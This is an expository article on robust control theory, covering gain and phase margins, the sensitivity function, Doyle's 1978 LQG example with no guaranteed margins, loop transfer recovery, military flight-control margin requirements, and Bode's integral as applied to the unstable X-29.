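# Robust control theory as an engineering precedent for worst-case guarantees

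## Feedback control, plant models and stability margins

Robust control theory deals with machines and processes whose behaviour the designer knows only approximately. Ordinary control design looks for a controller that works well on one mathematical model, while robust control demands a proof that the controller works on every system in a set of possibilities. Most of the theory dates from after 1980. Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum (1990), in *Feedback Control Theory*, remark that the need to account for uncertainty about the system seems obvious, yet control researchers found a tractable mathematical way to do so only in the early 1980s. The field is known for being hard to enter. Tedrake (2024), in *Algorithms for Walking, Running, Swimming, Flying, and Manipulation*, thinks that robotics and machine learning would gain from a closer connection with it and may otherwise reinvent many of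 its tools.

### The loop and its models

Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, whether it is a furnace, an aircraft or a chemical column. The controller computes the plant's input. In a feedback loop, a sensor measures the plant's output, and the controller bases its correction on the tracking error, which is the difference between the measurement and a command. According to Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control*, the first independent European example was Cornelius Drebbel's temperature regulator of the early seventeenth century, in which a thermometer worked a valve in a furnace flue and screws set the desired temperature.

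A system is stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output. Open-loop stability is a property of the plant alone. An iron ball hanging below an electromagnet is open-loop unstable, because a ball slightly too close is pulled harder and jumps to the magnet, while one slightly too far away drops. Closed-loop stability is a property of the plant and controller together, and feedback can create it or destroy it. In 1840 the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, analysed a feedback mechanism for keeping a telescope on a star as the Earth turned, and showed that such a mechanism could become unstable. The usual cause is delay, because a strong correction that arrives after the error has changed sign pushes the wrong way.

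To predict any of this the designer needs a model. Take a unit mass on a spring of unit stiffness, with a damper of strength a. Its position and velocity together form the state, the information that (with the future input) fixes everything the mass will do next. A state-space model collects the equations of motion in matrix form:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu, y = Cx

Here x is the state, u the applied force and y the measured position. The system's transfer function is G(s) = C(sI − A)⁻¹B, where I is the identity matrix and s a complex variable. For the mass, G(s) = 1/(s² + as + 1). The roots of the denominator are the system's poles. Each pole p contributes a motion that grows or decays like e^(pt), so the system is stable exactly when every pole has a negative real part.

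Setting s = jω in G(s), where j is the square root of −1, gives the frequency response G(jω). If the mass is shaken with a sine wave of frequency ω, then once the initial motion has died away it moves in a sine wave of the same frequency, |G(jω)| times as large and shifted in phase by the angle of G(jω). Engineers can measure this response without writing down any equations. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) plots the measured responses of many hard disk drives against the simple model that designers use for them. The model fits well up to 2 or 3 radians per second, on a frequency axis that the manufacturer rescaled for secrecy. Above that, the measured responses scatter around the model in both magnitude and phase.

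### Gain and phase margin

Stability margins are safety factors against mismatch between a plant and its model. They are defined using the loop transfer function L = PC, the plant times the controller, which describes how a signal changes on one trip round the loop. If L(jω) = −1 at some frequency, a sine wave at that frequency returns with the same size and the opposite sign. Subtracting the measurement from the command reverses the sign again, so the oscillation sustains itself. Harry Nyquist of Bell Labs showed in 1932 that engineers can judge stability by plotting L(jω) in the complex plane and counting how many times the curve winds round this critical point. His colleague Hendrik Bode introduced the gain and phase margins and the convention, still used in textbooks, of placing the critical point at −1.

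The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain can grow before the closed loop becomes unstable. Some loops also have a lower gain margin, a factor below which reducing the gain makes them unstable. Engineers usually quote gain margins in decibels, where a factor g is 20 log₁₀ g dB, so doubling is about 6 dB and a factor of ten is 20 dB. The phase margin is the extra phase lag, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate with its gain unchanged. Lag matters because every delay produces it, and a delay of τ seconds adds ωτ radians of lag at frequency ω.

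Consider the loop

L(s) = k / (s(s + 1)(s + 2))

which could describe a motor turning an antenna. The factor 1/s converts speed into angle, the other two factors are lags in the motor and its amplifier, and k is the gain that the designer picks. The closed-loop poles solve 1 + L = 0, which rearranges to

s³ + 3s² + 2s + k = 0.

At k = 6 the left side factors into (s + 3)(s² + 2), so two roots lie on the imaginary axis at ±j√2 and the antenna swings at 1.41 radians per second without dying down. For any positive k below 6, all three roots have negative real parts and the loop is stable. Above 6, two roots have positive real parts and the swings grow. The curve gives the same limit, because at ω = √2 the product s(s + 1)(s + 2) equals −6 and the curve crosses the negative real axis at −k/6. With k = 1 it crosses at −1/6, so the gain can rise sixfold, a margin of 15.6 dB. With k = 3 it crosses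 at −1/2, and the margin is a factor of 2, or 6 dB.

The phase margin is the difference between the phase lag of L and 180 degrees at the frequency where |L| = 1. It is about 53 degrees for k = 1 and 20 degrees for k = 3. The slower loop (k = 1) stays stable with up to 2.1 seconds of added delay, and the faster loop (k = 3) with up to about 0.36 seconds.

### The distance to −1

Each margin measures the loop's tolerance to a change in gain alone or in phase alone. Real systems, such as the disk drives, depart from their models in both at once. Seiler and colleagues give the example L(s) = 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). Its gain can grow by a factor of 3.6 before instability, and its phase margin is 29.1 degrees. Yet the loop becomes unstable if the plant's gain is only about 23 percent higher than the model's and its phase lags about 23 degrees more at the critical frequency.

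They also construct an extreme example, a seventh-order loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees that tolerates gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1. It meets the common requirement of ±6 dB and 45 degrees, but its Nyquist curve still passes close to −1. Controllers designed by hand with graphical methods seldom had enough adjustable parameters to produce such a loop. A computer searching over a rich class of controllers can easily produce one, since an optimiser may raise both margins while making the loop more fragile to simultaneous changes in gain and phase.

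A better measure comes from the sensitivity function,

S = 1/(1 + L),

the transfer function from command to tracking error. The name refers to a second property: for small errors in the plant model, S is the relative change in the closed loop's response divided by the relative change in the plant. It governs disturbances as well. Where |S(jω)| is below 1 the feedback reduces disturbances of that frequency, and where it is above 1 the feedback magnifies them, which, lecture notes from LTH (2018) point out, typically happens at some frequencies whatever the controller.

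The distance from the curve to the critical point −1 at frequency ω is |L(jω) − (−1)| = |1 + L(jω)| = 1/|S(jω)|, so the curve's closest approach to −1 is one over the peak of |S|. Unlike the gain and phase margins, this distance covers every direction of approach, and it guarantees a minimum for both margins. If the peak of |S| is 2, the curve stays at least 0.5 from −1, so the gain can at least double and the phase can slip by at least 29 degrees before the loop becomes unstable. Good gain and phase margins do not guarantee a low peak of |S|, as the seventh-order loop shows.

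The usual design target is a peak of at most 2, according to *Robust Control* (Seiler, 2019). For the antenna loop with k = 1, the curve comes within about 0.64 of −1 and the peak is about 1.6, which meets the target. With k = 3, the curve comes within 0.28 of −1 and the peak is about 3.5, well above the target even though the loop's 6 dB gain margin looks respectable.

The measure is usually very conservative, according to Doyle and colleagues, because it is one number for all frequencies. A loop can often tolerate a much larger model error at frequencies where its curve is far from −1. Models are also usually good at low frequencies and poor at high ones. A fuller account of robustness has to include a limit on the error at each frequency.

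### Disturbances on average and at their worst

Even a perfectly modelled plant is subject to disturbances, such as wind gusts on an aircraft, and the designer must describe them before measuring how well a controller resists them. Control theory has two standard descriptions, which lead to different measures of a system's size.

The first treats the disturbance as white noise, a random signal with equal power at every frequency, and judges the system by its average response. At frequency ω the output's power density is |G(jω)|² times the input's. White noise of unit density therefore produces an output whose root-mean-square value is

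‖G‖₂ = ( (1/2π) ∫ |G(jω)|² dω )^(1/2),

with the integral over all frequencies. This is the H2 norm. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control minimises a cost of this average kind, and its best-known embarrassment is John Doyle's 1978 example of an optimal controller with almost no stability margin.

The second description drops probability altogether. The disturbance may be any signal of bounded energy, where energy means the integral of the signal's square over time, and the system has to answer for the worst one. The measure is the H-infinity norm,

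‖G‖∞ = the largest value of |G(jω)| over all frequencies ω.

The peak of |G(jω)| over all frequencies equals the greatest possible ratio of output size to input size, where a signal's size is the square root of its energy. The output's energy is the input's energy at each frequency multiplied by |G(jω)|² and summed over all frequencies, so it cannot exceed the input's total energy times the peak of |G(jω)|². An input with its energy concentrated in a narrow enough band around the peak frequency comes arbitrarily close to this bound.

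The H2 and H-infinity norms can differ widely, as the mass on the spring shows. With damping a = 0.1, its H2 norm is 2.2 and its H-infinity norm is 10. Reducing the damping to 0.001 raises the H2 norm to 22 and the H-infinity norm to 1,000. White noise spreads its power over all frequencies and puts little into the narrow band where the mass resonates, while the worst-case disturbance is concentrated there. Tedrake reports the standard complaints that minimising an expected value (H2) gives no guarantee of performance and that preparing for the worst case (H-infinity) may be too cautious.

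A bounded disturbance cannot make a stable linear loop unstable, however much it moves the output, but an error in the plant model can. The H-infinity norm is useful for both problems because, with the small-gain theorem, it also gives a bound on the model error that the loop is guaranteed to tolerate without becoming unstable.

### What a guarantee covers

In robust control, a guarantee is a property proved for every member of a stated set. Doyle and colleagues call a controller robust with respect to a characteristic, such as stability, if that characteristic holds for every plant in a set. This set is called the uncertainty set, and the plant at its centre, which the designer works with, is called the nominal model.

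The classical margins fit this definition, and MIT's lecture notes *Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) spell out the set of plants each one covers. A phase margin above 30 degrees guarantees stability for every plant that differs from the nominal one only by a phase shift of up to 30 degrees in either direction. A gain margin does the same for plants that differ only in gain, up to the size of the margin. Few real plants belong to either set, which is the problem with quoting the two margins separately.

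Robust control uses larger sets of plants. Doyle and colleagues take a motor with negligible friction, nominal model 1/s², and an unknown delay of up to 0.1 seconds. At each frequency the possible delays trace an arc in the complex plane. Arcs are hard to compute with, so the designer encloses each one in a disc, which widens as the frequency rises, and proves stability for every plant within the discs. These include plants that no delay could produce, some with the wrong gain. The controller must stabilize them too, so it may have to give up performance on the plants that can occur, a loss engineers call conservatism.

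Conservatism also depends on how the designer chooses the uncertainty set. Suppose the plant is 1/(s − a) and the controller has a constant gain of 10. The closed-loop pole lies at a − 10, so the loop is stable for every a below 10. A disc-type test centered on the nominal value a = 0 certifies only the range from −10 to 10. It does not certify a = −50, although the loop is stable there. If the same test is centered on a = −100, the certified range becomes −210 to 10, even though the physical loop is the same. A loop that lacks a certificate may therefore still be stable, at least when the set includes plants that cannot actually occur.

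The proof guarantees nothing outside the set. Tedrake gives the example of a drone certified not to crash as long as peak gusts stay below 35 miles per hour. Such a guarantee is attractive because it requires only a limit on the wind, without needing a probability distribution over gusts, which would be much harder to establish. The certificate is no evidence about whether the drone would crash in gusts of 40 miles per hour.

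Mathematics cannot settle whether the real system belongs to the set. The designer can choose a set that covers every response measured so far, as one might with the disk drives. Doyle and colleagues write that covering everything the physical system could ever produce would be better but is obviously impossible, so the engineer always has to make a "leap of faith" from the model to the machine.

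## Doyle's 1978 example of an optimal controller with almost no stability margin

From about 1960, control theorists turned from shaping Nyquist curves by hand to deriving controllers by optimisation. The designer specified a model of the system, a description of the noise and a cost function, and a computer found the controller that minimised that function. The standard method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, minimised the average cost over random noise. John Doyle, at Honeywell in Minneapolis, asked what stability margins LQG controllers are guaranteed to have, and the whole abstract of his paper *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reads "There are none."

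### The regulator and its guarantee

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the part of LQG that decides how to act when sensors measure the whole state x. As MIT's *Interpreting LQR in the Frequency Domain* (2026) sets out, the designer supplies the matrices A and B of the model and chooses weights Q and R in the cost

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt,

with the integral running from now to infinity. Q penalises a state away from zero and R penalises control effort. The best control law is a constant matrix of gains, u = −Fx, with F = R⁻¹BᵀX, where X solves the algebraic Riccati equation

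AᵀX + XA − XBR⁻¹BᵀX + Q = 0.

The number xᵀXx is the lowest cost achievable from the state x, and the same F is optimal whatever the starting state.

This law has a property that nobody asked for when writing down the cost. Cut the loop at the plant's input, so that L(s) = F(sI − A)⁻¹B. For a plant with one input, the Riccati equation implies

|1 + L(jω)|² = 1 + h\*Qh/R, where h = (jωI − A)⁻¹B

and h\* is the conjugate transpose of h. The last term cannot be negative, so the Nyquist curve never comes closer than 1 to the critical point −1. The usual design target is only 0.5.

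The classical margins follow from the fact that the Nyquist curve stays outside the disc of radius 1 around −1. This disc covers the real axis from −2 to 0. Multiplying the gain by m moves the critical point to −1/m, which lies inside the disc for every m above one half. The loop therefore stays stable if the gain is increased by any amount or reduced by up to half. Any point on the curve at distance 1 from the origin is also at least 60 degrees from −1, measured around the origin, so the phase margin is at least 60 degrees.

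LTH's *History of Control* traces these margins to Rudolf Kalman in 1964. For plants with several inputs, Safonov and Fan's *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (1997) credits the gain margin to P. K. Wong's 1975 master's thesis at MIT. This margin holds even when the gains of all the inputs change at once. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans added the 60-degree phase margin in work published in 1976 and 1977.

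The LQR guarantee can be useful. MIT's *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) compares three controllers for a magnetically levitated object that require similar peak control effort. An LQR law with its gains tripled has a phase margin slightly above 80 degrees, compared with about 70 for another full-state design and less than 30 for a proportional-derivative controller. However, Harvey, Safonov and colleagues (1979), in *Optimal Linear Control*, the final report of a Honeywell research programme for the US Navy, note that an LQR loop's gain falls only in proportion to 1/ω at high frequencies. Many specifications require a faster fall because models are poor at those frequencies, but adding a filter to achieve it reduces the margin.

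### Adding the Kalman filter

Sensors seldom measure the whole state. The levitation experiment has three state variables and measures two, and every measurement contains noise. The LQG model therefore adds white Gaussian noise to the equations:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + w, y = Cx + v.

Here w disturbs the plant with intensity V, and v corrupts the measurement with intensity W. A Kalman filter runs a copy of the model alongside the plant and corrects it with each measurement:

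dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + K(y − Cx̂).

The gain that makes the estimate x̂ as accurate as possible is K = YCᵀW⁻¹, where Y, the covariance of the estimation error, solves a second Riccati equation:

AY + YAᵀ − YCᵀW⁻¹CY + V = 0.

The Kalman filter's Riccati equation is the regulator's with Aᵀ in place of A and Cᵀ in place of B, so the same software solves both. The LQG controller feeds the filter's estimate to the regulator as if it were the true state, giving u = −Fx̂.

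Designing the two parts separately gives the controller with the lowest average cost, a result called the separation principle. The estimate and its error are uncorrelated, so the average of xᵀQx splits into a part from the estimate and a part from the error. The controller cannot influence the error part, because the filter receives u and accounts for its effect exactly. The remaining problem is LQR with x̂ as the state. Athans (1984), in *The Remarkable Story of NASA Grant NGL-22-009-124*, dates LQG to 1961, when two pairs of researchers arrived at it independently, and adds that rigorous proofs took another decade.

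The word "exactly" carries the argument. Suppose the actuator is slightly stronger or weaker than the model assumes, so that the plant receives mu where the filter assumes u. The estimation error e then obeys

de/dt = (A − KC)e + (m − 1)Bu + noise.

The control signal now drives the error, the error feeds back into the control signal, and the separation is gone.

### The two-state example

Doyle's plant has two states, one input and one measurement:

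dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

The plant's transfer function from u to y is 1/(s − 1)², so it is unstable without feedback. The plant noise w has intensity σ and the measurement noise v has intensity 1. The cost is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

Both Riccati equations reduce to quadratics. The regulator's gains on the two states both equal f, where f² = 4f + q, so f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter's gains both equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

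Now let the true input gain be m. The closed-loop poles are the roots of

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + (d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df)s + 1 + (1 − m)df.

At m = 1 this factors into (s² + (f − 2)s + 1)(s² + (d − 2)s + 1), the regulator's polynomial times the filter's, and the loop is stable. Stability requires every coefficient to be positive. The constant term turns negative as soon as m exceeds

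1 + 1/(df).

If q = σ = 60, then f = d = 2 + √64 = 10, and the optimal controller keeps the loop stable only for gains between about 0.930 and 1.01, where 1 is the nominal gain. The upper limit leaves a margin of 1 percent, or 0.09 decibels, whereas engineers commonly ask for 6 decibels. The lower limit comes from the full Routh–Hurwitz test, which decides stability from the polynomial's coefficients alone. Requiring only that the coefficient of s be positive gives 0.92, which is too low because positive coefficients are necessary but not sufficient for the stability of a fourth-order polynomial.

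Increasing q, the weight on the state relative to control effort, and σ, the assumed plant noise, shrinks the stability margin further. *no gain margins lqg* (2017) uses d = f = 10,000, for which a gain one part in a million too high destabilises the loop. Doyle remarked that engineers often raised q and σ in the hope of making a design less sensitive.

When the whole state is measured, the same plant is easy to stabilize. The polynomial becomes s² + (mf − 2)s + 1, which is stable for every m above 2/f, or 0.2 when q = 60.

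The cause of the fragility is visible in the controller's own transfer function. For q = σ = 60 the measured signal passes through

C(s) = 100(2s − 1)/(s² + 18s + 101).

At zero frequency this equals −100/101 and the plant's transfer function equals 1, so the Nyquist curve starts 1/101 from the critical point. The sensitivity function at that frequency is 101, while the usual target is 2.

Nothing in the optimisation discouraged this. A constant w has no steady effect on y, because its direct effect on x₁ cancels its effect through x₂. A constant u moves x₁ and x₂ by equal and opposite amounts, so x₁ + x₂, the only combination of states in the cost, does not change. The noise model and the cost therefore both give slow signals little weight, falling to none at zero frequency. Low-frequency feedback brings no benefit in this problem unless the model is wrong.

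### How far the example generalises

No choice of the weights q and σ gives Doyle's example an upper gain margin above 6.25 percent, which is too small to be useful in practice. In the most favourable limit, as q and σ shrink towards zero, f and d both fall to 4 and the upper limit rises only to 1 + 1/16 = 1.0625. The true lower limit is then about 0.924.

Nor is the plant unusually hard to control. Consider a proportional-derivative controller with a noise filter, of the type that engineers tune by hand:

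C(s) = (10s + 25)/(0.01s + 1)².

This controller uses the same single measurement, stays stable for gains between about 0.21 and 18, and has a phase margin of 53 degrees. Its value on Doyle's cost function is about 25 million, compared with 8,000 for the LQG controller with q = σ = 60, and nearly all of that comes from measurement noise driving the actuator. LQG is therefore far better when the plant and the noise match the model exactly, but if the actuator is 2 percent stronger than modelled, the LQG loop diverges, and its error doubles roughly every 16 seconds if the model's time unit is one second.

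The noise in Doyle's example is unusual because the same random signal drives both states, in the proportion that hides slow disturbances from the sensor. In many real plants, a disturbance such as a gust or a load acts at the same place as the actuator, which here would mean on x₂ alone. The margins depend heavily on where the noise is assumed to act, and with enough assumed noise at the actuator they approach those of the regulator. An engineer with a sensible noise model might never encounter margins as small as those in Doyle's example.

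The example still rules out a general guarantee, since one counterexample is enough, but it does not show that LQG controllers are usually fragile. Doyle also wrote that open-loop stable plants can have vanishing margins, though the two-page note contains no such example. He concluded that LQG designers, like designers using classical methods, have to test the margins of each design.

### Loop transfer recovery

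The Honeywell group's repair turns this dependence on the noise model into a tuning knob. Harvey and colleagues describe it: while designing the filter, add fictitious noise at the plant's input, on top of whatever noise the model already has. In place of V the designer uses

V + ρBBᵀ

and raises ρ. As ρ grows, the filter relies less on its internal model of how the plant responds to u and more on the measurements. The loop's transfer function then approaches that of the full-state regulator, and with it the regulator's margins, which gives the method its name, loop transfer recovery.

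In Doyle's example the effect has a closed form. The upper gain limit becomes

1 + √(1 + ρ)/(fk), with k = 2 + √(2 + 2√(1 + ρ) + σ),

which reduces to Doyle's 1 + 1/(df) at ρ = 0. For q = σ = 60:

| Fictitious noise ρ | Gains for which the loop is stable | High-frequency controller gain, relative to ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 to 1.01 | 1 |
| 10⁴ | 0.41 to 1.55 | 7 |
| 10⁶ | 0.27 to 3.1 | 55 |
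| 10⁸ | 0.22 to 8.0 | 514 |
| Full state measured | above 0.20 | – |

The last column shows the drawback of a filter that relies more on its sensor. Such a filter passes more of the sensor's noise to the actuator, and its estimates are no longer the most accurate for the real noise. Harvey and colleagues describe ρ as a trade-off between stability margin and estimation accuracy. Full recovery also requires a plant without zeros in the right half-plane, which excludes, for example, a plant whose output first moves the wrong way after a step in its input.

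A designer who uses the method chooses the matrix V + ρBBᵀ to shape the loop rather than to describe the noise, so the controller is optimal for a disturbance that nobody expects to occur.

### The dispute over optimal control

When Doyle's note appeared, control engineers had already been arguing about optimal control for several years. Harvey and colleagues list the benefits claimed for it since 1960: optimal performance, guaranteed stability, a single design for all inputs together, and synthesis by computer. "With few exceptions, these benefits have not been realized," they wrote in 1979, and practising designers had kept to their older methods. Those methods handled one loop at a time, but designers using them worked to specified gain and phase margins, and nobody knew how to choose Q and R to meet such specifications.

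In their 1971 critique "Good, bad or optimal?", Howard Rosenbrock and P. D. McMorran had already objected that LQG ignored an essential requirement, that changes in loop gain should leave an adequate stability margin. Safonov and Fan recall that by 1975 most doctoral students in control no longer studied the classical methods. In their account, theorists had spent fifteen years on controllers that were stable and optimal provided the model was accurate enough. They point out that the model's accuracy largely determines what feedback can achieve.

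There is less evidence of practical failure than the episode's reputation suggests. Safonov and Fan give two cases. The first is a classified design study of an LQG controller for a Trident submarine, done by Systems Control Inc. with Athans as consultant. In simulations of moderately rough seas, the controller made the submarine surface unexpectedly. Safonov and Fan's source is Athans's remarks in a 1979 workshop report, and they mention no sea trial. The second case is a study of the F-8C Crusader, *The stochastic control of the F-8C aircraft* (1977), in which Athans, Castanon and colleagues acknowledged "certain theoretical weaknesses" and a need for pragmatic adjustments. They studied an adaptive scheme, so the problems cannot be attributed to plain LQG alone. Safonov and Fan's own diagnosis, made two decades later, is that both designs neglected stability margins.

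Athans, who had been a leading advocate of LQG, gives a compatible account of the early years. The first feasibility studies, mostly of navigation and guidance, had mixed results, and engineers had to adjust the theory by hand. For instance, they chose the plant-noise matrix so that the Kalman filter would not diverge. If such adjustments were routine, they may be one reason so few failures are on record. The other likely reason is that industry flew few pure LQG designs.

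In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) criticized both sides of the dispute. He wrote that optimal control had been tremendously successful in a variety of applications, but that LQG had had relatively little impact on practical feedback design. LQG's defenders had cited the regulator's margins as evidence of inherent robustness. Doyle wrote that those guarantees "were of no practical value" and called the whole notion of guaranteed margins "a bit silly", but deferred his reasons to another paper. One reason to agree is that the regulator's margins apply to a loop that measures every state and rolls off slowly, and few machines have such a loop. Another is that a margin common to all optimal designs does not measure how wrong a particular model might be. H-infinity control later addressed that by making the size of the model error part of the design problem.

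Ben Recht, a computer scientist who still teaches the example, calls the regulator's gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026). He holds that a controller becomes exceptionally fragile to model error as soon as it has to estimate the state from noisy measurements. That claim is broader than Doyle's result supports, since changing the noise model in Doyle's example restores most of the margin. Recht has a stronger case that real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes. In loop transfer recovery, too, the engineer has to decide how large ρ should be without guidance from the cost function.

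## Gain and phase margin requirements, and two aircraft that needed relief from them

The gain margin of 6 decibels, which Doyle's LQG controllers fell far short of, is a standard requirement for military aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *MIL-F-9490D, Military Specification* (1975), which covers the flight control systems of piloted aircraft, sets it together with a phase margin of 45 degrees. Two American research aircraft, the X-29 of the 1980s and NASA's current X-59, had trouble meeting these requirements, and both programmes were allowed lower margins.

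### The requirement of 1975

Townsend and Raymond, Boeing engineers under contract to the Air Force, explain the reasoning behind each clause of the specification in *Background Information and User's Guide for MIL-F-9490* (1975). The required margins depend on airspeed and on the frequency of the mode, the oscillation that would grow if the loop became unstable.

| Frequency of the mode | Normal operating speeds | At the limit speed |
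|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 Hz | ±4.5 dB, ±30° | ±3 dB, ±20° |
| From 0.06 Hz to the first aeroelastic mode | ±6 dB, ±45° | ±4.5 dB, ±30° |
| Above the first aeroelastic mode | ±8 dB, ±60° | ±6 dB, ±45° |

An aeroelastic mode is a vibration in which the airframe bends and the air loads change with it. The plus and minus signs mean that the loop must tolerate gain that is too low as well as too high, because an unstable airframe depends on feedback and can diverge if the gain drops. The limit speed is outside the normal operating envelope, and the Air Force was willing to accept less stability there. At 15 percent above the limit speed, the aircraft only has to be stable at its nominal gain and phase.

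The contractor has to meet the margins in the table with the least favourable centre of gravity, mass distribution and external stores, but varies only one feedback path at a time and holds the others at their nominal values. A loop like the seventh-order example described earlier would comply, because it has the required margins even though its Nyquist plot passes close to −1.

Townsend and Raymond list why the margins are needed. Models contain errors, and aircraft differ from their models and from one another because of weather, manufacturing tolerances, ageing, wear, minor failures and irregular power supplies. Mechanics make mistakes in calibration and adjustment. Most aircraft also undergo small modifications after entering service, and over several years these can add up to a significant change in the margins. The required margins increase with frequency because models and tests are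 less accurate at high frequencies.

The values of 6 dB and 45 degrees do not follow from this reasoning. They lie in the range used in earlier successful procurements, and Townsend and Raymond consider them the minimum for "largely trouble free service". For the separate test at zero airspeed, the specification requires 6 dB, but one of their references recommended 12 dB. To show why such ground tests are needed, they describe a B-52 whose new autopilot, when first installed, shook the control column at 4.2 Hz until an automatic disconnect tripped. Engineers fixed the problem by changing a filter and moving a force sensor.

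Most contractors were expected to show compliance by analysis. In a test, engineers can normally observe only the margins of a low-frequency mode, not the gain margins at higher frequencies. The analysis must include major nonlinearities, such as the limit on how fast actuators can move the control surfaces.

The specification also let a contractor, with the purchasing agency's approval, replace the table with margins derived from a sensitivity analysis of the errors and wear expected in service. The contractor chose how improbable an error had to be for the design to ignore it, based on how critical the control function was. The resulting margins had to be at least half of those in the table, or 22.5 degrees of phase for the middle band. Purchasing agencies had already relaxed some requirements of the previous edition for prototypes. According to Northrop's *Validation of MIL-F-9490D* (1977),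 the YF-17 fighter prototype followed that edition except for such deviations.

Responsibility for the requirement later passed to industry. In 2007 SAE, the engineering standards body, issued its own standard, *Aerospace – Flight Control Systems* (AS94900). On 22 April 2008 the Department of Defense replaced the 1975 specification with *Flight Control Systems* (MIL-DTL-9490E), which became inactive for new designs the same day, with an instruction to use the SAE standard. That standard still contains a table of gain and phase margin requirements.

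### Bode's sensitivity integral

Some plants make these margins very hard to reach whatever the controller. The reason is a conservation law for the sensitivity function S, which Bode published in 1945 and later researchers extended to unstable plants:

∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π (p₁ + p₂ + …)

The integral runs over all positive frequencies, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the real parts of the loop's unstable poles. The law holds for every controller that stabilizes the loop, provided the loop transfer function L falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies.

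Where feedback suppresses errors, |S| is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. If the plant and controller are both stable, the right side is zero, so reducing sensitivity at some frequencies increases it at others by an equal amount, as measured by the integral. Engineers call this the waterbed effect. If the plant is unstable, the right side is positive, and it is larger for faster instabilities.

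The proof for one unstable pole p starts from the fact that L is infinite at s = p, so S is zero there. Multiplying S by (s + p)/(s − p) cancels that zero and leaves the integral unchanged, because the factor has magnitude 1 at every s = jω. The logarithm of the product has no singularities in the right half-plane, so by Cauchy's theorem the integral along the imaginary axis equals one along a very large semicircle. On the semicircle, ln S shrinks like 1/s² and contributes nothing. The logarithm of the added factor behaves like 2p/s and contributes 2πp, half of which, πp, is the integral over positive frequencies.

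Gunter Stein of Honeywell made the law famous among control engineers with his lecture *Respect the Unstable*, given in Tampa in December 1989 (Stein, 1989). In the printed version, Stein (2003) calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares a control designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt but never gets rid of it. He recalls seeing Bode's result only once as a student, in an optional reading.

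All the useful shaping of S has to happen below what Stein calls the available bandwidth, the frequency up to which the loop follows its model. In theory the frequency axis is infinite, so the designer could spread the dirt too thinly to matter. For p = 6 radians per second, the total is 6π, or about 18.8, and spreading it evenly up to 400 radians per second raises |S| only to about 1.05. But L would then have to follow a circle of radius 0.95 around −1 all the way to 400 radians per second, and no real machine follows its model so precisely over so wide a range.

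Balancing a stick on one's hand shows the effect. A stick of length ℓ with its mass at the top has an unstable pole at √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so shorter sticks fall faster. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at roughly 10 to 15 radians per second. At 12 radians per second, the lowest possible peak of |S| is about 2.1 for a four-foot stick and 4.4 for a one-foot stick. A peak of 4.4 guarantees a phase margin of only 13 degrees.

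### Stein's estimate for the X-29

The X-29 was about as unstable as the one-foot stick. Grumman built two of these experimental jets, which had forward-swept wings and, ahead of them, small control surfaces called canards. The lift acted in front of the centre of gravity, so any nose-up motion increased the lift and pushed the nose up further. The designers wanted a little of this instability at supersonic speed, because the tail of a stable aircraft pushes down against the lift. But at subsonic speed the lift acts further forward, which made the X-29 much more unstable. Its pole was as high as 6 radians per second, so an error could double in about 0.12 seconds.

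Stein assumed the most favourable shape for the sensitivity function. It rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the highest frequency at which the pilot needs good performance, then stays flat at its peak M up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond that. The first part contributes Ω₁(ln M − 1) to Bode's integral and the flat part (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M. Setting the sum equal to πp gives

M = exp( (πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ ).

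With p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, M is 1.73. A peak of M guarantees a phase margin of 2 arcsin(1/(2M)), here 34 degrees. Stein worked out a loop with approximately this shape, and its phase margin was 35 degrees. Guaranteeing 45 degrees requires a peak of at most 1.31, which by the formula for M requires an available bandwidth of 82 radians per second.

According to Stein, the design teams did not do this calculation first. They used automated synthesis methods, which hid the limit, and argued heatedly over what each team was doing wrong before agreeing that the problem was the aircraft. He writes that the X-29 flew only because "special specification relief was granted". His rule of thumb for later aircraft is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole. For p = 6 and Ω₁ = 3, even that would guarantee a phase margin of only about 41 degrees.

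Bode's integral limits how low the peak of |S| can be, but the specification sets separate requirements for gain and phase margins. A loop can have a larger phase margin than its peak guarantees, so the limit on the peak does not translate directly into a limit on the margins. *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, by Grauer of NASA's Langley Research Center, includes an example among six detailed linear models of the X-29's pitch axis. The models cover three flight conditions with the normal digital controller and its analogue backup.

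| Flight condition | Controller | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak of \|S\| | Gain margins (dB) | Phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 ft | digital | 1.51 | 1.3 | −9.6, +13.5 | 49.2° |
| Mach 0.26, 4,000 ft | backup | 1.52 | 1.3 | −6.6, +20.1 | 45.6° |
| Mach 0.70, 20,000 ft | digital | 2.86 | 1.8 | −8.6, +8.1 | 45.0° |
| Mach 0.70, 20,000 ft | backup | 3.05 | 1.7 | −8.0, +9.7 | 39.2° |
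| Mach 0.90, 8,000 ft | digital | 5.12 | 2.7 | −6.8, +5.0 | 35.0° |
| Mach 0.90, 8,000 ft | backup | 5.18 | 2.0 | −4.3, +6.4 | 35.4° |

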